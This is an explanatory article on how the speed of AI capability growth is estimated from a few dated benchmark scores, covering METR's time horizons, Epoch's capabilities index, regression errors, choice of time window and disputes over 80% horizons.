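# Estimating How Fast AI Systems Improve from Infrequent Evaluations

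## Levels, rates and changes of rate in AI evaluation

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and scoring the results. Testers mostly do this when a company releases a new model, so the record on any one measure is a handful of dated scores, weeks or months apart, each with some error. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests the leading models as its capacity allows, so its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, may not include a model until some time after its release, or at all. People infer the speed of improvement from these scores rather than measuring it directly.

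AI researchers, investors and governments have an interest in how fast AI is improving. The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that, in April 2026, AI researchers and Wall Street investors were studying METR's best-known chart for signs that the AI boom was tapering off or speeding up. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 30 countries, needed an update between its yearly editions.

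The figures in that update also show why a single benchmark is a poor guide to speed. Over roughly the first ten months of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to about 25%, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from about 75% to 85%. These are gains of 20, 15 and 10 percentage points over much the same months, but the percentages alone don't show which was the largest advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything and the test stops separating them.

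### Four scores

Suppose developer A releases a model every six months, and a tester scores each one without error on a scale with no upper limit. The scores are 100, 104, 108 and 112. Each score is a *checkpoint*, a dated evaluation result for one model. The *level* is a model's capability on a stated scale at one date, here 112 in July 2026. The *rate* is the change in level per unit of time, here 8 points a year, which is the slope of the trend line through the scores.

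| Invented series | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
| Developer B | 94 | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 |
| A, with acceleration | 100 | 104 | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| A, with a level shift | 100 | 104 | 108 | 116 | 120 |

In July 2026, developers A and B have models at the same level, so a customer who cares only about capability has no reason to prefer either. B's rate of improvement is 12 points a year and A's is 8, so if these rates hold, B will be four points ahead a year later. *Acceleration* is an increase in the rate itself. B has a higher rate than A but has not accelerated, because it gained six points in every half-year.

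Now let A's fourth score be 116 instead of 112, so that A gained eight points in the last half-year, compared with four in each earlier one. A's rate may have doubled in January 2026, to 16 points a year. Or A may have gained an extra four points once, for example from a much larger model, with no change in its later rate. Such a jump is called a *level shift*. Both explanations fit the four scores equally well, so no statistical method can distinguish them from those scores alone. The next score should be 124 if the rate doubled and 120 if there was a level shift, but with an error of a few points on each score, even that could leave the matter open.

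Real scores do not come on a ready-made scale like this one. Two instruments supply most of the scales in use.

### The time horizon

METR's chart plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

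The researchers first timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. They took the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful attempts' times as the length of each of these tasks. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human attempt. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

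That leaves, for each model, a set of success rates against task lengths. The last step is to fit a curve through them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fit yields two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

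A hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, succeeds 50% of the time on one-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The time horizon is easy to misread. As METR has explained, a two-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes the tasks it solves much faster than a person would, so the horizon is not the time it can work on its own. It is also not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it in nearly those words before setting out the correct procedure. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the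 original study, but it completed several tasks that take a person more than four hours and would have failed about one time in five on tasks that take a person around 20 minutes.

A horizon is a level on a particular suite of tasks, and METR has changed the suite. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, a version that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It re-estimated 14 models on this version, and all their horizons moved somewhat. That suite too was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

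### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis because their range is so wide that they are hard to show on a linear one. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of two seconds. On a linear chart that put o3's 110 minutes at a height of 11 centimetres, GPT-2 would sit about 0.03 millimetres above the bottom, and a model with half or twice its horizon would be indistinguishable from it. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from METR's chart of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, and the distance between them on the axis is the same as the distance from 40 minutes to 400.

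The axis also makes one kind of growth easy to recognise. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, then after x days it is h₀ · 2^(x/d). Taking logarithms turns that into a straight line whose slope depends only on d, so exponential growth looks straight, and the rate becomes a number of doublings per year, 365/d. The factor by which the horizon grows in a year is

2^(365/d)

Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days to the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, the horizon doubles 1.76 times a year, growing by a factor of about 3.4. They found a possibly faster pace for 2024, which Ho and colleagues put at a doubling every four months (about 122 days), or a factor of 8 a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11.5 at the slower pace and 64 at the faster one.

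On a logarithmic axis, "twice as fast" means twice as many doublings per year. A developer that goes from 1.76 doublings a year to 3.52 raises its yearly growth factor from 3.4 to 11.5, whereas doubling the factor itself would give 6.8. In this field, acceleration means a shortening doubling time. A horizon that doubles every 207 days gains more minutes each year than the year before, but it is not accelerating in this sense because its logarithm climbs at a constant rate. If the doubling time keeps shortening as growth proceeds, the growth is *superexponential*, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward.

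### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other instrument starts from benchmarks that already exist. The difficulty, in the account of Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, is that a test tells models apart only in the middle of its range. A bad model scores 0% and so does a far worse one; a very good model and a still better one both score 100%. Ho and colleagues put this into a formula:

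score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of a model and D is the difficulty of a benchmark, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α describes how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. When α is high, a small increase in capability can raise the expected score from near zero to near 100%.

Under this formula, scores on a single benchmark can misrepresent a long trend. Suppose a benchmark has α = 1 and D = 0, and the best model's capability starts at −4 and rises by one unit a year. The yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The annual gain starts at about 3 points, reaches 23 in the middle and falls back to 3, even though capability rises at a constant rate. An observer with only this benchmark would report an acceleration and then a slowdown, both caused by the shape of the curve.

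The remedy is to link tests of different difficulty through the models they have in common. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0, a hard one has unknown difficulty, and both have α = 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 0, and has no score on the hard one. A newer model has scores on both. Its 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2, and its 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The newest model has a score only on the hard test, and its 73% puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4. The oldest and newest models can therefore be placed four units apart on one scale, even though they were never run on the same test.

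Real benchmarks also differ in slope, and their scores never agree this neatly. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have linked the benchmarks only weakly. The zero and unit of the resulting scale are conventions, and the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a rescaled version.

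METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability score both borrow from item response models, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it. These times are expensive to collect, but they allow results to be expressed in minutes and hours. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well models perform, which costs almost nothing but produces a score with no everyday meaning. The two measures still rank models similarly. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, a linear fit between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. A steady rise in the capability score therefore corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time for the time horizon.

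In the same study, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 were at the same level, 2.51 in the paper's units. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier, the best score reached by any model up to a given date, was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated the leading companies. These levels don't show which company was improving fastest.

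Telling a level shift from an acceleration has also become a practical problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. METR published a chart of these scores in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, with no change in rate, but holds that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal forum post, redrew the chart and preferred a mixture of the two, with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. When a jump and an acceleration happen together, as they can, a single trend line drawn through the jump will overstate the new rate.

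### Four views and three disputed points

People who study these series hold four views. Some hold that the data determine the growth rate more precisely than any level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that changes to the analysis moved doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Others see one acceleration, in 2024, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the slope of the trend changed in April of that year. A more recent view is that progress has sped up again since late 2025. This view rests largely on METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should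 they be?* (2026). The fourth view, which conflicts with the other three, is that the data cannot yet distinguish between the possible trajectories. Lee took this position on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours.

Researchers disagree about whether equal steps on the measuring scale mean equal progress, what happens to a trend when the best models reach the ceiling of the tests, and whether growth on benchmarks matches growth on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark growth does not match growth on real work, citing data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

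## How a growth rate is estimated from a few dated scores

Each doubling time in this debate comes from the slope of a line fitted to a handful of horizons. Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 207 days, for example, rests on about a dozen models from six years. Fitting the line takes a few lines of arithmetic, which also show how precisely a few scores can determine the rate.

### The line and its error

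The first step is to take the logarithm of each horizon. Base 2 is convenient, because a rise of one unit is then one doubling. The next is to plot the logarithms against the models' release dates and find the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. This method, ordinary least squares, is the one Kwa and colleagues used. The slope of the line is

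b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, y is the logarithm of its horizon, the bars mark averages and Σ means a sum over all the models. With t in years, b is in doublings per year and the doubling time is 365/b days. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no logarithm, and its slope comes out in points per year.

The further a model's date is from the average date, the more its score affects the slope. The first and last models therefore affect it most, and a model in the middle of the series hardly affects it.

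If the points scatter around the true line by a typical amount σ, and each model's scatter is independent of the others', the standard error of the slope (the typical size of its error) is

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

For n models at even intervals over a span T, the dates have a variance of about T²/12, so the sum is about nT²/12 and

SE(b) ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

Doubling the span halves the error. Doubling the number of models within the same span reduces it by only 29%.

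Suppose an invented series has 16 models, one a quarter for four years. Their scores scatter around the trend by half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4), and the true rate is two doublings a year. The standard error of the estimated rate is then 0.5 × 3.46 / (4 × 4), or about 0.11 doublings a year. The range within two standard errors of the true rate corresponds to doubling times of about 165 to 205 days.

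Using only the last year of scores cuts both the time span and the number of models to a quarter, so the standard error grows by a factor of 4 × √4 = 8, to about 0.87 doublings a year. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is then 0.3 to 3.7 doublings a year, so the doubling time could be anywhere from a little over three months to more than three years.

Acceleration is harder to measure than a rate because it is a difference between two slopes. Suppose an analyst splits the four years into halves and fits a line to each. Each half has half the span and half the models, so its slope has 2√2, or about 2.8, times the error of the four-year slope. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by √2, bringing it to four times that of the four-year slope, or 0.43 doublings a year. Forcing the two lines to meet in the middle does not reduce this error.

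In this series, a change in the rate must be almost 0.9 doublings a year to be two standard errors from zero. If the rate rose from 2 doublings a year to 2.5 halfway through, shortening the doubling time from 183 days to 146, the analyst would probably miss it. Estimating the change as precisely as the single rate would require 16 times as many models over the same four years, or about ten years of data at the same pace of releases.

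### Three models from METR's table

METR's January 2026 table has the data for a real example. Its figures illustrate the method but are not current, because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | log₂ of the horizon | Half the interval, in doublings |
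|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 1.81 | 1.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 5.91 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 8.32 | 1.05 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 2.42 doublings in 273 days, or one doubling every 113 days. The squares of independent errors add, so the uncertainty in that growth is √(0.86² + 1.05²) = 1.36 doublings. The true growth could then be between 1.06 and 3.78 doublings, which gives a doubling time between 72 and 259 days. That range is rough, partly because the calculation treats METR's lopsided intervals as symmetrical.

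From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 6.51 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The uncertainty is slightly larger, at 1.49 doublings, but it applies to a period 3.6 times as long, so the range narrows to between 123 and 196 days. A least-squares line through all three points gives 155 days, close to the 151 from the outer pair, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too near the average date to affect the slope much.

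The three points suggest an acceleration but don't establish one. The doubling time was 174 days between the first two models and 113 days between the last two, a rise from 2.1 to 3.2 doublings a year. But both rates depend on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 60 minutes. If that score is too low, the first rate comes out too low and the second too high. Allowing for this, the change in rate could be anything from a fall of 1.1 doublings a year to a rise of 3.3.

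These ranges assume that the errors in different models' horizons are independent, but Kwa and colleagues found that they are highly correlated. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Subtracting the logarithm of one model's horizon from that of another removes the error they share. If the errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the range for that pair would shrink from 72–259 days to 90–153. The range for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would probably shrink less, since their horizons differ by a factor of about 90 and so depend largely on different tasks.

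Kwa and colleagues avoided the assumption by resampling. They made 10,000 artificial versions of their data by randomly drawing task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and calculated the slope for each version. Every model in a version is scored on the same tasks, so errors that the models share in the real data stay shared in the resampled data. The 95% interval around the estimate of 207 days was 166 to 240 days.

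### Where the line starts

Anyone who fits a line has to choose its first date. METR published doubling times for three starting years, on both its original suite and TH1.1:

| Models released since | Original suite, days (95% interval) | TH1.1, days (95% interval) | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | ×3.6 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | ×6.9 |
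| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | ×17 |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so the line from 2019 uses the old horizons for those models. The growth factors in the last column are calculated from the TH1.1 doubling times. The yearly factor is less than 4 or more than 17, depending on where the line begins.

A short window avoids mixing an old rate with a new one. Suppose that in the invented four-year series the rate was 2 doublings a year for three years and then 4 in the last. A line through all 16 models has a slope of about 2.3 and a standard error of only about 0.11, so the analyst gets a narrow interval around a number far from the current rate. A line through the last four models gives the current rate on average, but its standard error is 0.87, so it could easily come out at 3 or 5. The long window is better if the rate has been constant, but nobody can know that before choosing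 the window.

All three windows also include the newest models, so their doubling times are not independent measurements. An error in the newest model's horizon affects the shortest window most. In the invented series, overstating the last model's horizon by one doubling raises the slope by 0.09 doublings a year when the line covers all four years, and by 1.2 when it covers only the last year. In METR's real data, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a fifth would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 159 days for the outer pair and from 113 to 130 days for the later pair.

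METR's change of task suite had this effect at both ends of the line. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early points and higher late ones make a line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the difference comes from a change in what the suite measures.

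Kwa and colleagues had run into the problem of short windows while developing the method. Their first fits covered only models from 2023 and 2024 and had very wide error bars. Dropping the two 2023 models changed the doubling time from about six months to about three, so they wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the line back to 2019. Even in the finished study, they had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models. METR's January table gives no interval for the line from 2024.

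The line from 2023 is better supported. Its interval on TH1.1, 107 to 161 days, excludes the longer line's 196 days, which is some evidence that the rate has not been constant since 2019. The gap also appears in results published after the January table. Poleg's *Old/New*, a collection of charts, uses a later METR results file with data up to April 2026 and reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. The comparison assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

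### Which models enter the fit

Companies release many models that are no better than the existing ones, such as smaller and cheaper versions, and a line through all of them would describe the product range more than the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared several curves on four capability measures, prepared the data in four ways:

- **Record-setters.** A model counts only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. METR and Epoch AI have normally used this rule.
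- **Named releases.** The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind count, and minor variants do not.
- **Daily maximum.** Every day has a data point, which is the best score any model has reached by then.
- **Interpolated records.** Every day has a data point here too, but it lies on a straight line between one record and the next.

Because scores contain error, the rule for record-setters selects models partly by luck. If a tester evaluates four equally good models, the highest of the four scores will on average be about one standard deviation of the error above the true value. If that standard deviation is half a doubling, the record rises by about half a doubling without any improvement in the models. A constant number of tests per year would raise all the records about equally and not change the slope, but if the number grows, later records gain more from luck and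 the line becomes too steep. A single lucky score can also keep the next few models out of the data, even when they are slightly better than the record holder.

Choosing models by name avoids this, but someone has to decide which variants are minor. It also limits the series to three companies, excluding records set by any other developer.

The daily maximum has a different bias, which comes from the timing of releases. Suppose a developer's capability rises steadily by two doublings a year, and it releases its current best model every six months in the first year and every two months in the second. The daily maximum stays flat between releases while capability keeps rising, so it is behind by an average of half a doubling in the first year and a sixth of a doubling in the second. Its yearly average therefore rises by 2.33 doublings, although the developer gained only 2. An analyst would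 calculate a doubling time of 156 days instead of 183, solely because releases became more frequent.

Interpolation removes this effect, since the line between two records rises through the gap. The daily maximum is the right measure of what the public could use on a given day, and shorter waits between models are a real gain for users. But an estimate of how fast developers are improving should not count that gain.

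Daily data can also give a false impression of precision. Three years of daily values make more than a thousand points, but if a dozen models produced them, n in the formula for the standard error is still about 12. To allow for this, Epoch AI tested the stability of its results by removing continuous blocks of a tenth of the daily data instead of single days. Its broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

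None of these rules can supply a score for a model that nobody tested. The August 2026 copy of METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. Missing models reduce n, but they bias the slope only if the tester's reasons for skipping them are related to how good they are.

The release date is also an imperfect guide to when a capability existed, because a company may hold back a finished model for a few weeks or several months. Unlike random errors in the scores, which leave the slope right on average, random errors in the dates flatten it. Date errors of about a month would lower the slope by roughly 8% in a one-year window and by less than 1% in a four-year one. Kwa and colleagues got largely the same results when they used estimated training dates instead of release dates.

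### From a rate to a date

People often want the growth rate in order to forecast when models will reach some longer horizon. If the horizon is h₀ at date t₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches a target H at

t₀ + d · log₂(H/h₀)

Unlike an error in the rate, an error in the level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. Suppose every horizon on the chart is too high by a factor k. Models then need log₂ k more doublings to reach any target, so with a doubling time of d days, they reach it d · log₂ k days later. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, which take almost two years at 207 days per doubling and under ten months at 89. Because the delay is limited, Kwa and colleagues could argue that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents capable of many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

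An error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and applies METR's three doubling times from the January table. The targets of a working week, month and year are among those in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 196.5 days | At 130.8 days | At 88.6 days | Spread |
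|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.9 | June 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 | 10 months |
| 167 hours | 5.0 | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6 | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 | 30 months |

If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were half as long, every date in a column would be one doubling time (between three and seven months) later. The choice of starting year shifts the date by more than that even for the 40-hour target, and by two and a half years for the 2,000-hour target.

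The forecasts also diverge when we fix the date and predict the horizon. For the end of 2026, the same three doubling times give horizons of about 22, 45 and 124 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by then. The researcher had forecast software engineering capabilities when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, and a month later those forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

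For a fitted line, one formula covers both kinds of error. The standard error of the line's height at date t is

√(σ²/n + SE(b)² · (t − t̄)²)

The first term is the error in the overall level and is the same at every date. The second comes from the error in the slope and grows with distance from the middle of the data. Four years past the end of the invented 16-model series, the error is 0.66 doublings, or a factor of 1.6 in the horizon. If the forecast uses only the last four models, the error is 3.9 doublings, or a factor of 15. Both figures assume the true line stays straight.

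Published forecasts usually get their ranges from resampling, and the ranges depend on what the researchers resample. *The Customer Is the Builder* draws new sets of models 10,000 times and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. Its ranges include the uncertainty in the trend line that comes from the particular set of models, but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues varied the tasks, the runs, the models and several choices of method. They estimated that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They also wrote that it could reach one month as soon as early 2027 if the 2024–2025 trend continued, a date outside that interval.

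Most of their own uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work, neither of which resampling can measure. The first can at least be tested with later models, so *The Customer Is the Builder* also fits a line to only the models from before coding agents took off and compares the line's predictions with the horizons of the models that followed.

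## The view that the growth rate is known better than the level

Kwa and colleagues trusted their doubling time of 207 days more than the horizon of any single model. Their human times came from more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. Each model's horizon had a wide margin of error, even with the human times treated as exact. The models shared much of that error, so the margin on the doubling time was only about 19% either way.

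A sensitivity analysis with 10,000 random perturbations of the data supported the same conclusion. The fit hardly changed when the researchers weighted the tasks differently, altered the strength of the regularisation or weighted the models unequally in the regression. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% also barely changed the doubling time, which was 204 days at 80%.

The seven-month figure is out of date. METR's revised suite, TH1.1, gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The title of METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026, makes the same contrast between rate and level. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The case for trusting the rate rests on how errors behave on a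 logarithmic scale, so it does not depend on any one of these doubling times.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, so every task length t is too large by a factor of 2. The models' successes and failures stay the same, and the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) depends only on the difference between log h and log t. The best fit therefore has the same β and a horizon h twice as large for every model. On a base-2 logarithmic axis, every point moves up by one unit, so the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, doesn't change.

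Real errors are rarely so uniform. If e is the error in the logarithm of each model's horizon, and t now stands for the model's release date, the error in the slope is

Σ(t − t̄)e / Σ(t − t̄)²

which is the slope of a line through the errors themselves. An error of any size drops out if every model has it. Random errors add scatter, and only errors that tend to rise or fall with the release date bias the slope.

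The choice of whom to time is a large source of error in the level. Kwa and colleagues gave problems from METR's software to outside contractors and to the people who maintain that software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of one hour in contractor time could therefore be about 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. If the ratio between the two groups' times were the same on every task, both sets of times would give the same doubling time.

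Critics of METR's human times have mostly disputed the level. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calculates that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, from people it had recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more, although it offered bonuses for finishing quickly. These are good reasons to doubt that a one-hour task takes a typical engineer one hour, but they cast doubt on the doubling time only if the distortion is proportionally larger or smaller on long tasks than on short ones. Naam disputes the rate itself but grants that a 100-fold error in the level amounts to only seven doublings.

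The shape of the fitted curve can also distort a single horizon. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of the six tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. In the comments on the post, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated the success rate separately around each task length, without assuming an overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. Both checks used METR's tasks, so they rule out the logistic curve as the cause of the trend, but a peculiarity of the tasks could still be the cause.

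### A reanalysis of the human times

ErnestScribbler examined the human times more directly in November 2026. METR treats the average time of a task's successful human attempts as exact, which ignores the failed attempts and the uncertainty of an average over a few people. For tasks that nobody completed, METR uses a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the horizons and then to the doubling times.

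| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Less than 10% |
| Add a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | Less than 10% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Up by 28–47% | Less than 10% |

Counting failed attempts raises the horizons because a failure is evidence that the task takes longer than the average successful time. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least four hours, which is 41% longer.

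People fail more often on long tasks, so this correction should be larger for the newer models, whose horizons are longer, and should make the line steeper. But the effect is small. Even corrections of 28% for the oldest model and 47% for the newest would add only 0.2 doublings to the growth over the whole series, compared with the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

ErnestScribbler's post is informal, and AI wrote practically all of the code, though it is public and others can check it. The 10% limit also applies only to changes in how the analysis treats human times. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite, and the choice of starting year matters even more. The rate is therefore robust for a given suite and period, which is a narrower claim than saying the current rate is known to within 10%.

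A doubling time that is accurate to 10% is also less useful for near-term forecasts than it sounds. If the horizon estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.3, every forecast date shifts by 1.2 doubling times. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts a date by that much only if the target is 12 doublings away, so for closer targets the error in the level affects the forecast more.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

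Some users of METR's chart care more about the 80% horizon, because a model that fails half the time is of limited use to them. This number is on weaker ground than the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limitations that the two are not fully independent, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Once the fit has determined h and β, the 80% horizon is

h · 4^(−1/β)

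The hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Suppose its successor is better at tasks of several hours and equally good at short ones, and the new fit gives h = 90 minutes and β = 0.6. The successor's 80% horizon is then 9 minutes, even though it is no worse at tasks of any length.

Jonas Moss made a more serious criticism in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss fitted an item response model in which tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. Some tasks in the suite were as hard for AI models as tasks more than 20 times as long. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too high by roughly a factor of ten.

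The argument depends on what "80% success" means. Moss distinguishes a model's *typical* success rate, on tasks of average difficulty for their length, from its *marginal* rate, which is its expected success on a randomly chosen task of that length. For example, if a model succeeds on 98% of easy tasks, 80% of average ones and 25% of hard ones, and the three kinds are equally common at a given length, its typical rate is 80% but its marginal rate is only 68%. The marginal rate is lower because success on the hard tasks is 55 points below 80%, while success on the easy ones can be at most 20 points above it. With β = 0.86, tasks would have to be about 3.4 times shorter for the marginal rate to reach 80%.

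A success rate of 50% has as much room to rise as to fall. The same spread of difficulty gives rates of 92%, 50% and 8%, which average 50%, so the two definitions agree. The marginal rate is the relevant one for a user with a random task of a given length.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method was closer to Moss's marginal definition than to the typical one. It fits one curve to all the runs, so the results for one-hour tasks already include the unusually hard ones. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with about 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 minutes under the marginal one. He also argued that noise in the human completion times flattens METR's curves, so a better analysis would raise the 80% horizon.

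Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed with Moss that marginal success was the right definition. But Barry's Bayesian model, which used the earlier version of the suite, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. Moss's analysis included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, and Barry had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average.

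Moss withdrew the claim that METR had computed typical success, but doubted that its numbers were marginal either. Moss also thought that any estimate of an 80% horizon from the public data would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. So two analysts using the same definition had reached different results, one about one-eighth of METR's and the other twice as high as METR's.

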